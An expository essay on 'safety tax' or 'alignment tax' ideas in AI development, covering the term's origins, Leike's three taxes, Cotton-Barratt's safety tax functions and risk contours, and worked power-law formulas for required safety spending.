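# Safety tax functions: modelling how much safety work AI development needs as it advances

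## What a safety tax is and what it measures

A safety tax is the amount of resources spent on making a technology safe, divided by the amount spent on making it capable. In artificial intelligence, the term and its near-synonym "alignment tax" cover the extra work of getting a system to do what people want without serious harm. If a developer spends 100 units of resources on capability (a larger model, longer training) and 10 on safety (testing, monitoring, training the model to refuse dangerous requests), the safety tax is 10/100, or 10%. Safety's share of the whole budget is slightly lower, at about 9%, and the gap between the two figures widens as the tax grows. Safety takes half the budget at a tax of 100% and nine-tenths at 900%.

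A safety tax can be measured in units other than money. Computing power and researchers' working months convert fairly easily into dollars, but delay and lost performance are harder to convert. A model that comes out six months late, or that solves fewer maths problems after its safety training, is a loss to its developer, but adding that loss to the payroll requires choosing an exchange rate. Different writers therefore count different things. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), which tries to make models safer by adding synthetic data to their early training, counts how complicated a technique is to implement and how much general capability the model loses. *Discovering alignment windfalls reduces AI risk* defines a tax as an investment that the company expects to help with alignment and that lowers its bottom line over the next 3 to 12 months. By this definition, a precaution that pays for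 itself within that window is not a tax, though it still uses some of the developer's 110 units.

Much recent technical work uses the term more narrowly still. *SAVeR$^2$* (2026), a paper on models that reason step by step before answering, defines the safety tax as the drop in reasoning performance relative to the same model before safety training. "Performance loss" is a clearer name for this drop, because it excludes the money, labour and time spent on the training.

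### Where the term came from

The idea of a safety tax predates the term. *Aligning an AGI adds significant development time* (Yudkowsky, 2017) described it as extra time needed to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system that matches people across most intellectual work. The paper compares two projects with the same ideas about capability and similar computing power. One hurries where it can but stays careful enough to keep its chance of success above 25%. The other cuts every possible corner and builds an unaligned superintelligence. Yudkowsky claims that the careful project will normally take at least 50% longer or two years longer, whichever is less. If the reckless project takes two years, the careful one takes at least three. If the reckless project takes ten, the careful one takes at least twelve. These figures refer to serial time, meaning time spent on steps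 that have to follow one another.

Yudkowsky supports this mostly by analogy. He writes that NASA produced almost bug-free code for some projects at 100 times the cost per line, and that a space probe needs unusual amounts of checking because nobody can repair it after launch. He also lists delays he would expect in an AI project: building a separate AI to inspect the first one, sending every major action past a human, and stopping to understand an anomaly instead of patching until the system runs again. The analogies make it plausible that high-reliability engineering is slow, but none of this measures how slow. Yudkowsky offers 50% as a floor that any experienced project manager would accept.

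The size of a safety tax is hard to measure because it isn't obvious which work counts as safety. Yudkowsky remarks that most of the cost of a rocket goes into keeping it from exploding. But a rocket that explodes also fails to deliver its payload, so most of that work could be counted as capability. Similarly, an AI model that ignores its instructions is both less safe and less useful, so work on getting it to follow them could be counted as either.

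Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher then at OpenAI, gave the idea its current name. He also discussed the problem without using that name in an undated essay. *Technical and social approaches to AI safety* measures a system's efficiency by comparing its cost with that of the cheapest system that could do the same task. A safe system with 90% efficiency costs about 11% more than its cheapest rival, while one with 10% efficiency costs ten times as much. Christiano thought there was a good chance that society could handle a 10% gap, but that it was pretty unlikely to handle a tenfold one because the advantage of unsafe systems would compound. If they were ten times as productive, he estimated, the resources invested in them would gain influence by a factor of 30 to 1,000 per decade, and even a few defectors would soon matter. These are rough guesses from a deliberately simple model, but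 they led him to conclude that researchers gain more by taking safe systems from 10% to 90% efficiency than from 1% to 10%. He thought the last stretch to 100% matters less, because social arrangements can probably cover it.

According to Wiktionary, the name *alignment tax* comes from a talk that Christiano gave in August 2019 at an effective altruism conference in San Francisco. He credited the idea to Yudkowsky and described the tax as the "cost that I incur if I insist on alignment". (The EA Forum, the movement's discussion site, lists the talk under April 2020, so citations give both years.) Christiano distinguished between *paying* the tax and *reducing* it. Paying means persuading companies and governments to bear the cost, or helping them agree to bear it together. Researchers can reduce the tax by improving kinds of algorithm that are already easy to align until they compete with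 the rest, or by finding ways to align the algorithms that developers use anyway. For the developer with 110 units, paying means keeping the 10 units for safety in the budget when a rival spends nothing on it, while reducing means finding a way to get the same safety for 3 units.

Christiano posted the talk's overview slide that October, in *AI alignment landscape* (2019). Shah (2019), in *[AN #74]: Separating beneficial AI into competence, alignment, and coping with impacts*, pointed out that Christiano applied the tax only to alignment, meaning that the system tries to do what people want. His scheme treated making the system competent enough to succeed, and coping with AI's effects on society, as separate problems. Later usage has mostly dropped this restriction.

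### Leike's three taxes

Jan Leike, who worked on alignment at OpenAI, divided the alignment tax into three parts in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* (Leike, 2022). The first is the performance tax, the ability that a model loses compared with an unaligned baseline. He suggests expressing it in computing power, so that the tax is T% if the aligned model needs T% more computation per answer to match the baseline's score. A model that always has to produce two answers and keep the better one has a tax of 100%. Leike gives a figure of 40% for a model that needs the best of four answers on a tenth of its tasks. That is correct if the model makes the four attempts in addition to an ordinary first one. If the first attempt counts among the four, the extra computation is 30%.

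The development tax covers researchers' time, computation and payments to the people who rate a model's answers. Leike's example is InstructGPT, the version of OpenAI's GPT-3 language model that the company trained on human feedback to follow instructions. He guessed that developing it cost 5 to 20% as much as developing GPT-3, though he called this estimate "pretty rough". He thought most of this cost did not depend on the model's size, so the percentage would shrink as models grew more expensive, unless developers put more effort into aligning the expensive ones, which he expected them to do.

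Leike's third part, the time-to-deployment tax, is the wall-clock time it takes to turn a raw trained model into one aligned well enough to release. This took about nine months for GPT-3. By the time Leike wrote, OpenAI could reuse its data and code, and the process took about three months. He warned against assuming that this improvement would continue, because more capable models would at some point need different techniques, and the infrastructure for those did not yet exist.

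The three kinds of safety tax matter in different settings. A company selling access to a model may find even a 10% performance tax prohibitive, since its customers can easily switch to a competitor. A laboratory that uses AI systems for alignment research isn't competing to sell their output, and Leike thought a tenfold or even hundredfold performance tax could be acceptable there. Delay would still do harm if capabilities kept advancing in the meantime.

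### Zero, prohibitive and negative taxes

The *Alignment Tax* entry on LessWrong, the discussion forum where much of this literature appeared, describes two limiting cases. With no tax, aligning a system doesn't reduce its performance, so nobody has a reason to deploy an unaligned one. The maximum tax means that alignment destroys all of a system's performance, leaving a choice between unaligned AI and no AI. The forum's editors expect the real tax to fall between these extremes. In practice, a tax becomes prohibitive long before the maximum, when the people who would have to bear it refuse.

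Unlike a government's tax, a safety tax has no set rate, collector or penalties, so developers can decline to pay it by skipping the safety work. The money they do spend stays in the project instead of going to a treasury. The word "tax" is also misleading when the spending improves capability as well as safety, because the net cost can then fall below zero.

The usual way of calculating a performance tax allows negative values. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) defines the tax as a model's score on general tests before safety training minus its score afterwards, so a fall from 70 to 68 is a tax of 2 points and a rise from 70 to 71 is a tax of −1. *SAVeR$^2$* counts only losses, so its tax can't be negative. The ratio of safety spending to capability spending can't be negative either, because spending can't be. But the net cost of safety work can be negative, for example if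 10 units of spending on it yield capability that would otherwise have cost 12.

Leike points out that raw language models are awkward to use because they continue text instead of trying to help. In OpenAI's tests, people preferred a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to a GPT-3 more than a hundred times its size. He adds that this comparison leaves out content restrictions, which may make a model less useful when it refuses legitimate requests. *The case for a negative alignment tax* (2024) argues more generally that alignment work can also improve capabilities. It reports a survey of more than a hundred grant-funded alignment researchers, in which about 65% disagreed that alignment research and advancing capabilities are mutually exclusive, but the survey measured opinions rather than the tax itself. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a review of how language models are tested, is more cautious. It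 concludes that existing studies measure different aspects of the trade-off and support testing safety and usefulness together, rather than assuming that improving one must reduce the other.

The strongest reply to the optimists accepts their examples of alignment work making systems more useful. A LessWrong comment that begins "Here are some different things you might have clustered as 'alignment tax'" distinguishes the average effect of alignment work on a system's usefulness from the difference in difficulty between building the nearest safe transformative AI and building the nearest dangerous one. Training on human feedback may make every chatbot on the market more pleasant and useful, but a dangerous superhuman system may still be easier to build than a safe one.

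### The tax required and the tax paid

A single percentage also doesn't show how long the cost lasts. The developer who has spent 100 on capability and 10 on safety faces a 10% tax at that point, whether the safety spending bought a lasting solution or every further 100 spent on capability will require another 10 on safety. If capability spending later reaches a total of 1,000, the tax over the whole period will be 1% in the first case and still 10% in the second.

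Leike considers two cases. In the first, each new generation of AI needs a fixed amount of new alignment work. If that work would cost 1% of the new system's development cost, but the AI systems doing it have a 1,000% tax of their own, the total is 11%, which a developer might well pay every time. This works only if the tax does not rise from one generation to the next, because a rising tax would compound. In the second, a fixed amount of work finds a solution that holds for systems of any capability. The percentage then hardly matters compared with whether humanity can pay for the discovery before it is too late. *Safety tax functions* (Cotton-Barratt, 2024) combines the two cases by letting the tax vary with capability.

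The tax that varies in this way is the required tax, which would keep risk within some stated tolerance. The actual tax is what developers spend on safety, and it may be far lower. If our developer's actual tax is 10% and the required tax is 30%, the shortfall is 20 units for every 100 of capability. Many definitions of the alignment tax don't distinguish the two, so a tax of zero could describe either a developer who doesn't need to spend anything on safety or one who ignores it.

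A required tax also means little without a stated tolerance for failure. Yudkowsky's careful project has to succeed only a little more than one time in four, and a stricter standard would presumably take longer than his extra 50%. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) sets out what a usable definition must specify. It defines an "alignment burden" as the amount of a stated resource that a stated method needs to bring a model of given capability from a stated starting point to a safety target, which consists of a particular test and a tolerated level on it. The burden therefore depends on the method and the test. Failures that the test misses add nothing to the measured burden, so a developer can meet the target and still fall short of what safety requires.

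When the tax takes the form of delay, a developer's lead over its rivals limits how long it can delay. *Brainstorm of things that could force an AI team to burn their lead* includes the view that a safety-conscious group would need to be on course to reach AGI more than a year ahead of the others, because alignment would use up that time. Economists model the tax in terms of money. In *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax*, a summary of a paper written with Robert Trager and Nicholas Emery-Xu, competing developers divide their spending between safety and performance. Performance determines how well they compete and safety determines the probability of a disaster, but the model doesn't require developers to spend enough on safety.

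## How required safety effort is drawn against capability

In *Safety tax functions*, Owen Cotton-Barratt draws the required safety tax as a curve against capability. The essay applies to any technology that becomes more dangerous as it becomes more powerful. It contains no data, its curves are sketches, and Cotton-Barratt says he may not have made the concepts "fully crisp".

### Problems that end and problems that continue

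Cotton-Barratt calls a safety problem once-and-done if it has a solution that people can keep applying with trivial resources compared with those the technology itself requires. His examples include noise on a communication line, which engineers overcome with error-correcting codes (extra symbols that let the receiver detect and repair mistakes), and fire in buildings, where fire-resistant materials keep working in much larger buildings than anyone first planned. Ongoing problems change along with the technology. In computer security, each advance in the underlying infrastructure gives attackers new ways in, so defenders have to keep developing new protections.

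Once-and-done and ongoing safety problems can be plotted on a graph with capability on the horizontal axis and the safety level needed to avert the danger on the vertical axis. Both curves start near the bottom left corner, because people need little protection from a powerless technology, and rise from there. The once-and-done curve flattens when someone finds the solution, while the ongoing curve keeps rising to the right-hand edge.

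Cotton-Barratt then adds a mixed curve, which rises steeply until a major problem is solved and more gently afterwards. He thinks this pattern is common, and even his own examples show it. Error-correcting codes always use a little capacity, and many individual security holes can be fixed cleanly, but new ones keep appearing.

Fire protection is still expensive, even on the gentler slope. Hall's *The Total Cost of Fire in the United States* (2014) put it at 2.5% of the cost of building private homes, 4% for public buildings and 12% for other private buildings. Measured against the rest of the construction cost, as a safety tax would be, 12% becomes almost 14%. These percentages are rough. The two lower ones come from a 1970s student project that used architects' and engineers' estimates for a few reference designs. The 12% comes from conversations with people at a few companies, which may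 have been unusually careful about fire. *Total Cost of Fire in the United States* (Zhuang, Payyappalli and colleagues, 2017) counted many more kinds of spending, including fire departments, maintenance and insurance, and put the total at $273 billion for 2014, compared with losses of $55 billion. Builders have long known how to make buildings resist fire, but they still pay for it in every building.

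### From a safety level to a safety tax

The first graph does not define a unit of capability or safety. Cotton-Barratt measures both by inputs, meaning the amount of work expected to be needed to reach a given level. Both axes can then use the same unit, such as dollars or researcher-months. If C is the total capability effort so far and S is the total safety effort so far, the tax is S/C, and a constant tax is a straight line from the origin. The 100% line rises at 45 degrees, and the 10% line rises by one unit of safety effort for every ten units of capability effort.

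He objects that this version makes taxes of around 100% look normal, because the 100% line runs through the middle of the picture while a 1% line almost touches the horizontal axis. He adds that it makes different eras of a technology hard to compare, because the early decades are squeezed into the corner if spending has grown a thousandfold.

Logarithmic axes solve both problems. On a logarithmic axis, each equal step multiplies the quantity by ten, so the distance from 1 to 10 is the same as the distance from 1,000 to 10,000. If the tax is a constant τ, then S = τC, and taking logarithms gives

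log S = log C + log τ.

Every constant tax is now a 45-degree line, and the size of the tax affects only the line's height. The lines for 1%, 10% and 100% are parallel and one step apart. Cotton-Barratt treats them as guides to policy. If a technology's curve stays below the 10% line throughout, developers can keep the technology safe with a constant 10% tax.

His last change is to plot the tax on the vertical axis. Since log τ = log S − log C, each point drops by log C, which grows towards the right, so lines that rose at 45 degrees become flat. A once-and-done curve, which was flat after the solution, now falls at 45 degrees. An ongoing problem can have a rising, constant or falling tax, depending on whether the required safety effort grows faster than capability effort, at the same rate, or more slowly.

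The table below uses invented numbers to show the three shapes. Each cell gives the total safety effort required so far, followed by the tax. In the mixed case, every 100 units of capability effort beyond the first 1,000 require 2 more units of safety effort.

| Capability effort so far | Once-and-done | Ongoing | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 (1%) | 0.1 (1%) | 0.1 (1%) |
| 100 | 10 (10%) | 10 (10%) | 10 (10%) |
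| 1,000 | 500 (50%) | 100 (10%) | 500 (50%) |
| 10,000 | 500 (5%) | 1,000 (10%) | 680 (6.8%) |
| 100,000 | 500 (0.5%) | 10,000 (10%) | 2,480 (2.5%) |

By the last row, the ongoing problem has required twenty times as much total safety effort as the once-and-done problem, although its tax never went above 10%. The highest tax therefore doesn't determine the total effort, and the final version of the graph shows only the tax directly.

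In a footnote, Cotton-Barratt points out a flaw in using cumulative totals: they combine spending on research with spending on applying it, so the required tax depends on how much of each the developers have done. For example, two developers might each spend 1,000 on capability, one putting 900 into research and 100 into running the resulting system, and the other doing the reverse. They would share a position on the horizontal axis but could need quite different amounts of safety work, because the first may have a more powerful system and the second has one in much wider use. Cotton-Barratt sets the problem aside because research and use probably grow together in practice. That assumption seems reasonable for an ordinary commercial product, but it is less reliable for a laboratory that keeps its strongest system for internal use.

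Cumulative totals also don't show how much a developer has to spend at a given moment. Suppose a developer has spent 100 on capability and 10 on safety, and the required tax rises from 10% to 50% by the time capability spending reaches 110. Total safety spending then has to reach 55, so the developer must spend 45 on safety while spending 10 on capability. That is a tax of 450% on current spending, although the graph shows 50%.

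### What makes a tax hard to pay

Cotton-Barratt uses the final graph to ask how hard it would be for people to coordinate on always putting enough effort into safety. He names four features of the curve and ranks them by importance, though he calls the ranking a guess.

He puts the height of the peak first. If the required tax never exceeds 0.1%, he expects a relatively easy time. If safety spending ever has to reach 1,000 times capability spending, he thinks that would take very serious coordination. The second factor is how suddenly the tax rises. People may find a sharp rise harder to meet than a gradual one, particularly if capability arrives in large jumps. Just after a jump, almost all new work might have to go into safety for a while, as in the 450% example.

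Duration is third, because people may accept a heavy burden more readily if it is close to a one-off. The long-run level comes last, but it still matters because competition will eventually have time to act on whatever burden remains.

The essay gives a reason for each feature but not for their order, and the long-run level may deserve a higher place. Christiano's rough calculation of how unsafe systems gain influence depended on an advantage that compounds over decades. By that reasoning, a large permanent tax could do more damage than an even larger one that lasts a year. Ranking the long-run level last makes sense if it is 2%, but much less sense if it is 200%. Some models leave out the long-run level. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) assumes in its baseline that the danger ends once AI outperforms top human experts at virtually everything, for example because such a system,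 if still under control, can help align its successors.

It is also easy to misread how sudden a peak is and how long it lasts, because the horizontal axis shows effort, not time. Suppose the required tax stays near its peak while total capability effort grows tenfold. If the total triples every year, the peak lasts about two years. If it doubles every month, the peak lasts a little over three months. The curve looks the same in both cases, but a government trying to negotiate an agreement would find them very different.

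### Whether there has to be a peak

Cotton-Barratt expects the safety tax for AI to peak when systems are mildly to moderately superintelligent, but his argument that a peak exists applies to technologies in general. A technology too weak to hurt anyone needs hardly any safety work, so the tax starts low. At technological maturity, there is nothing important left to discover about making the technology more capable or safer. The only remaining safety work is using it safely by the best methods, which he takes to be a constant fraction of the cost. Somewhere before maturity, developers still have safety research to do as well as this routine work, so the tax may be higher in the middle than at either end.

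The two ends are more convincing than the middle. Capability research is also unfinished before maturity, and spending on it makes the tax smaller. Suppose that safe operation costs 5 for every 100 spent on running the technology. Let K be the total spent on running it, and let R_C and R_S be the totals spent on capability research and safety research. Once the research is complete, the tax is

(0.05K + R_S) / (K + R_C).

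As K grows, the tax approaches 5%, but from above only if R_S is more than 5% of R_C. If capability research totals 1,000 and safety research 200, the tax is 12.5% when K is 1,000 and 6.4% when K is 10,000, so the curve falls from a peak towards 5%. If safety research totals only 20, the tax is 3.5% and then 4.7%, so the curve rises towards 5%, though it could still have peaked earlier if most of the safety research had to come first. This condition is not in the essay, but it follows from its definitions. It makes a peak likely where routine safety takes little effort and safety research is hard, but the case for a peak is weaker where routine safety takes a lot of effort.

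Cotton-Barratt says the curve may never rise above its long-run level. He thinks this is most likely if people finish all the safety research before the efficiency research. Safety spending then consists only of routine work, while efficiency research still adds to capability spending. When the efficiency research ends, the same routine work makes up a larger share of spending. He also says the curve may have several peaks as a technology passes through different regimes. In that case, a fall in the required tax would not show that the highest peak had passed.

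In a field like computer security, required safety effort would settle at a constant long-run level only if attackers also ran out of discoveries. Otherwise, defenders would still need to respond to new attacks after their own technology had stopped changing.

Car safety offers real cost data to compare with the sketch. *Cost and Weight Added by the FMVSS* (Simons, 2024) estimates how much the safety equipment linked to US federal standards has added to the cost of the average new passenger car, based largely on engineers taking vehicles apart and costing the components. In 2019 dollars, the equipment cost $352 in 1968, $607 in 1976, $552 in 1985, $1,641 in 2001 and $2,428 in 2019. The 2019 figure is 9.2% of the average price of a car, or about 10% of the price without the equipment.

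Car safety costs show no early peak far above their later level. They rise in steps as new equipment, such as air bags and antilock brakes, spreads through the fleet. Between steps, they sometimes drift down as manufacturers learn to make the same parts more cheaply. They fell by 9% between 1976 and 1985, a period in which no major new standard took effect after the first year or two. Individual pieces of equipment look a little like once-and-done problems, while car safety as a whole looks like an ongoing one.

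This is only weak evidence against Cotton-Barratt's peak. Regulators tightened the standards over the period, so the series does not track the cost of meeting a fixed tolerance for risk. It also plots costs by calendar year instead of by capability. Most importantly, it counts the cost of the equipment in each car, plus a standard markup for manufacturers' fixed costs and dealers' margins. It has no separate total for safety research, and the peak should come from unfinished research. The series is better evidence about routine costs, which rose for half a century in this case.

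### Risk contours

More safety work usually reduces risk without removing it, so Cotton-Barratt replaces the single curve between safe and unsafe regions with a set of risk contours. Each contour joins points with the same risk and shows the tax needed at each capability level to stay within a given risk tolerance. Contours for stricter tolerances lie higher on the graph.

A reader can follow the contour for a given risk tolerance to find the required tax, or draw a horizontal line at the tax they expect the world to adopt and see which contours it crosses. In an invented example, holding risk at the peak to 10% takes a tax of 20%, holding it to 1% takes 60%, and holding it to 0.1% takes 200%. Developers who keep the tax at 60% throughout run a 1% risk at the peak and a smaller one on either side, where the contours are lower. If they keep it at 20%, they run a 10% risk at the peak.

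Cotton-Barratt leaves open what a given risk level means because he wants the analysis to suit any definition, but anyone putting numbers on the contours has to choose one. For example, a 1% risk could mean a 1% chance of catastrophe over the whole of development, or a 1% chance at each of 20 separate stages, which comes to about 18% overall.

The distance between contours shows how much extra safety a given amount of money buys. For a well-understood problem, Cotton-Barratt expects the contours to lie close together, because greater safety mostly means more redundancy against accidents. For example, if basic protection costs 100 and fails one time in ten, and independent backups cost 5 each and fail equally often, then reducing the risk to 10%, 1% and 0.1% costs 100, 105 and 110. Zhuang and colleagues estimate that US spending on fire safety rose by 141% after inflation between 1980 and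 2014, while losses fell by 47%. Part of that spending protected a larger economy, so the figures don't give the cost of halving the risk, but they show that even a familiar problem can need much more than a cheap backup.

For AI, Cotton-Barratt thinks the contours may lie far apart because people have little idea how hard the problem is. He explains the reasoning more clearly in *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty*, an earlier article for the Global Priorities Project. It assumes that spending some threshold amount D solves a problem completely. Someone who knows very little about D might spread their belief evenly over orders of magnitude, and think D as likely to fall between 10 and 100 as between 100 and 1,000. In a follow-up post, he says that the expected benefit then grows roughly with the logarithm of the resources spent, so each tenfold increase in spending adds about the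 same chance of success.

Suppose D lies between 1 and 10,000, with belief spread evenly across orders of magnitude. Then 10 units of work give a 25% chance of success, 100 give 50%, and 1,000 give 75%, so the contours for a 75%, 50% and 25% risk of failure are a factor of ten apart. A large amount of predictable work brings the contours closer together on a logarithmic scale. If the problem also requires 1,000 units of routine work, reaching the same three risk levels takes 1,010, 1,100 and 2,000 units.

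The strictest contours depend heavily on the upper limit for D. Reducing the risk of failure to 1% takes an effort of about 9,100 if the limit is 10,000, and about 89,000 if it is 100,000. The earlier article says that the evenly spread belief is only an approximation within some plausible range, and the top of that range is a guess when nobody has solved the problem. Someone who wants a very low risk from AI is therefore relying on the least supported part of the graph.

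These contours partly describe what people know, so they can move without any change in the technology. Cotton-Barratt says they may narrow as people see how development goes, or stay wide if the evidence doesn't show how hard the problem is. How much people need to spend depends largely on whether they can recognise a solution when they have one. If they can, they stop at D, which in the example with a limit of 10,000 means spending about 1,090 on average and always succeeding. If they can't, they have to spend more than eight times as much to reduce the risk of failure to 1%.

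### What the graphs leave out

Cotton-Barratt ends with a list of ways reality may depart from his model, without saying how much each one matters. One is that the developer of the most capable system may need to meet a stricter safety standard than the minimum for everyone else. Two graphs could represent this, but he thinks the truth is a continuum, since the danger may depend on how far ahead the leader is. Simplifying this is tolerable when estimating how much effort safety takes, but it is a bigger problem when predicting what developers will do, because each developer's required tax then depends on its rivals' progress.

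Another limit is that neither capability nor safety is really a single quantity. *Can the Safety Tax Be Highly Concentrated?* shows that if an AI developer applies a 100-fold tax to the most dangerous 0.1% of its systems' actions, the average tax across the whole system is only about 10%. A developer that spreads the same 10% evenly over all actions appears at the same point on the graph, but may leave the dangerous ones badly protected. Concentrating the tax keeps the total low only if the developer can identify the dangerous actions, or arrange the work so that they happen in few places. This advantage is lost if the risk turns out to lie in many kinds of task at once.

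Cotton-Barratt gives the example of a change in technical approach that makes earlier investment less relevant. Suppose developers have spent 500 on safety, 400 of it on methods for a kind of system they then abandon. The graph still shows 500, but a problem that looked once-and-done has partly reopened, and the required effort starts to rise again. This is more serious for AI than the averaging problem, because a developer can choose to spend more on dangerous actions today but can't know which of today's methods will apply to the next kind of system.

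Cotton-Barratt also doubts whether smooth curves are appropriate. If capability jumps, developers must either have done the safety work in advance or pause afterwards to catch up. Budgeting for the work in advance may not be enough. He notes that some safety work may have to wait until a certain level of capability exists, and that people may need time to learn to use things or to think them through.

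This dependence on serial time is the most serious limit. A graph with effort on both axes treats 100 researchers working for one month as equal to 10 researchers working for ten, whereas Yudkowsky's original claim was about steps that must follow one another. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) instead models safety knowledge as building up month by month and adds a separate danger from rapid gains in capability. In its assumed calibration, quadrupling the share of resources that goes to safety makes learning only 1.5 times as fast. A developer that quadrupled the usual share for only a quarter of the time would put the same total resources into safety as one that kept to the usual share throughout, but would learn less than 40% as much.

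## Formulas for the curve, with worked numbers

The simplest formula for a required safety tax comes from the model of competing developers mentioned earlier, which Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023) present in full in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*. If Xp is the compute that a developer spends on performance and Xs the compute it spends on safety, then

p = B·Xp^β

s = A·Xs^α·p^(−θ)

Here p is the system's performance and s is its safety, expressed as the odds that the developer does not cause a disaster. The probability of a safe outcome is s/(1 + s), so odds of 9 (9 to 1) mean a 10% risk of disaster.

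The constants A and B set how productive the spending is. The exponents α and β give the returns to compute. At α = 0.5, the odds of staying safe grow with the square root of safety compute, so doubling them takes four times as much compute. The last parameter, θ, sets how much performance reduces safety. At θ = 1, doubling a system's performance halves its odds of staying safe unless the developer spends more on safety. A negative θ would mean that better systems are easier to keep safe. Jensen and colleagues suggest that θ may be low or negative where only safe products sell, and give self-driving cars as an example.

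Compute is the only input, so researchers' time isn't counted, and each developer chooses its spending once. Treating Xp and Xs as the running totals C and S is therefore an extra assumption, but it turns the two formulas into a safety tax function.

### The required tax as a power law

Substituting the first formula into the second gives

s = (A/B^θ)·Xs^α·Xp^(−θβ).

To find the required tax, fix s at the odds that match the tolerated risk and solve for Xs:

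Xs = (s·B^θ/A)^(1/α)·Xp^(θβ/α).

Dividing both sides by Xp gives the tax:

Xs/Xp = (s·B^θ/A)^(1/α)·Xp^(θβ/α − 1).

The bracket sets the height of the tax, and the exponent on Xp sets its direction. The tax rises with capability effort only if θβ is greater than α. The product θβ measures how fast capability spending erodes the odds of safety, and α measures how fast safety spending restores them. (The same comparison decides whether dearer compute makes identical competitors safer in the model.)

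To keep the arithmetic easy, suppose α and β are both 0.5, and the required tax is 10% when capability effort is 100. The table gives the required tax for three values of θ.

| Capability effort | θ = 0.5 | θ = 1 | θ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 1,000 | 3.2% | 10% | 100% |
| 10,000 | 1% | 10% | 1,000% |

At θ = 1, quadrupling the capability effort doubles performance and halves the odds of safety. Quadrupling the safety effort doubles the odds back to their original level, so the tax stays at 10%. At θ = 2, the same quadrupling of capability effort cuts the odds to a quarter, and restoring them takes 16 times the safety effort. At θ = 0, performance doesn't affect safety. A fixed amount of safety effort is enough forever, and the tax falls in inverse proportion to capability effort, as it does after someone solves a once-and-done problem.

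The formulas also give the risk to a developer who keeps the tax fixed at 10%. Multiplying both kinds of spending by c multiplies the odds by c^(α − θβ). If the risk starts at 10%, a hundredfold increase in both budgets lowers it to about 3% at θ = 0.5, leaves it at 10% at θ = 1, and raises it to 53% at θ = 2.

θ determines only how the required safety tax changes as systems improve, although Jensen and colleagues describe a high θ as a large safety tax. A technology can have a θ of 1 and still be prohibitively expensive to make safe. With α = 0.5, making safety spending a tenth as productive (dividing A by 10) would multiply the required tax by 100 at every level of capability.

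### What a stricter tolerance costs

The same bracket contains s, so it also gives the distance between risk contours. Reducing the risk from 10% to 1% raises the odds s from 9 to 99, a factor of 11. Required safety compute grows as s^(1/α), so at α = 0.5 this reduction takes 11² = 121 times as much compute. Reducing the risk from 1% to 0.1% multiplies the requirement by about another 102. If a tax of 10% holds the risk at 10%, a 1% risk needs a tax of 1,210%, and a 0.1% risk about 123,000%.

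These figures depend heavily on α. Going from a 10% risk to a 1% risk multiplies the required compute by about 14,600 at α = 0.25, by 11 at α = 1 and by 3.3 at α = 2. The invented contours described earlier, with taxes of 20%, 60% and 200% for the same three risk levels, would need an α of about 2. Doubling the safety effort would then roughly quadruple the odds of safety, a far more optimistic assumption than the square root that Jensen and colleagues use in their example.

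The multiplier of 121 is the same at every level of capability, so the contours are parallel lines on logarithmic axes. Cotton-Barratt allowed for contours that draw closer together as people learn how hard the problem is, and a power law with fixed parameters can't represent that.

Each developer also needs more safety compute to meet a given overall risk tolerance when there are more developers. In the paper's base case, each developer has an independent chance of causing a disaster. To keep the combined risk of five developers at 10%, each must be about 97.9% safe, which means odds of 47 instead of the 9 required of a lone developer. At α = 0.5, each of the five needs about 27 times as much safety compute as a lone developer with the same performance and overall tolerance.

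### Why power laws don't produce a peak

Taking logarithms of the required tax gives

log(Xs/Xp) = constant + (θβ/α − 1)·log Xp.

This is a straight line, so the tax can rise forever, fall forever or stay level, but it can't rise to a peak and then fall.

Adding several power laws together, one for each kind of risk, can produce a trough in the tax but never a peak. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* proves that the slope of such a sum on logarithmic axes never decreases as capability grows, because the fastest-growing term takes up an increasing share of the total. For example, suppose one risk requires safety effort of C^0.5 and another requires 0.01·C^1.5. The combined tax is 101% at C = 1, 20% at C = 100 and 101% again at C = 10,000. Someone with data only up to C = 100 would see a falling tax and might expect it to keep falling.

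The proof assumes that every term keeps growing or shrinking as a fixed power. A peak requires a term that grows quickly at first and then levels off, as research spending would if the research eventually succeeded.

### A research bill and a running cost

The next formula is an illustration constructed to have a peak. It does not come from the literature, and its numbers are not estimates:

S(C) = R·C²/(C² + C₀²) + a·C

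The first term represents safety research. It starts near zero, reaches half of its final value R when capability effort is C₀, and then levels off. The second term represents ongoing safety work, such as monitoring systems in use, and equals *a* times capability effort. The risk tolerance doesn't appear separately because the values of R, C₀ and *a* already depend on it. A stricter tolerance would presumably raise R and *a*.

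Dividing by C gives the required tax:

S/C = R·C/(C² + C₀²) + a.

The tax peaks at R/(2C₀) + a when C = C₀, and its long-run level is a. With R = 200, C₀ = 100 and a = 0.02, the peak is 102% and the long-run level is 2%.

| Capability effort so far | Research bill so far | Running cost so far | Tax on the total | Tax on the next unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.0 | 0.2 | 22% | 41% |
| 58 | 50 | 1.2 | 89% | 132% |
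| 100 | 100 | 2 | 102% | 102% |
| 1,000 | 198 | 20 | 22% | 2.4% |
| 10,000 | 200 | 200 | 4% | 2.0% |

The peak is wide, with the research part of the tax staying above half its maximum from about C = 27 to C = 373, a fourteenfold increase in capability effort. By the end of the table, the ongoing part of the tax has grown to match the research part, and from then on it makes up most of the total.

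### The tax on the next unit of capability

The last column of the table is the marginal tax, meaning the safety effort that one more unit of capability effort makes necessary. It is the slope of S(C):

dS/dC = 2R·C·C₀²/(C² + C₀²)² + a.

The marginal tax peaks at C = C₀/√3, which is about 58 here, where it is about 132%. The average tax, S/C, is only 89% at that point and still rising. It rises as long as the marginal tax is above it, so it peaks where the two are equal, at C = 100. For this family of curves, the research part of the marginal tax always peaks about 30% higher than the research part of the average tax, and at 58% of the capability effort at which the average peaks.

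The marginal tax can also differ widely between two points with the same average tax. The average tax is 22% at both C = 10 and C = 1,000, but the next unit of capability requires 0.41 units of safety work at C = 10 and only 0.024 at C = 1,000, because by then the developer has done almost all of the research.

This matters to a developer who budgets year by year. Suppose its total capability effort is 25, its safety effort is 12.3, as the curve requires, and its capability total now doubles every year.

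| Year | New capability spending | New safety spending required | Tax on the year's spending | Tax on the total at year's end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 | 28.7 | 115% | 82% |
| 2 | 50 | 61 | 122% | 102% |
| 3 | 100 | 62 | 62% | 82% |
| 4 | 200 | 32 | 16% | 49% |

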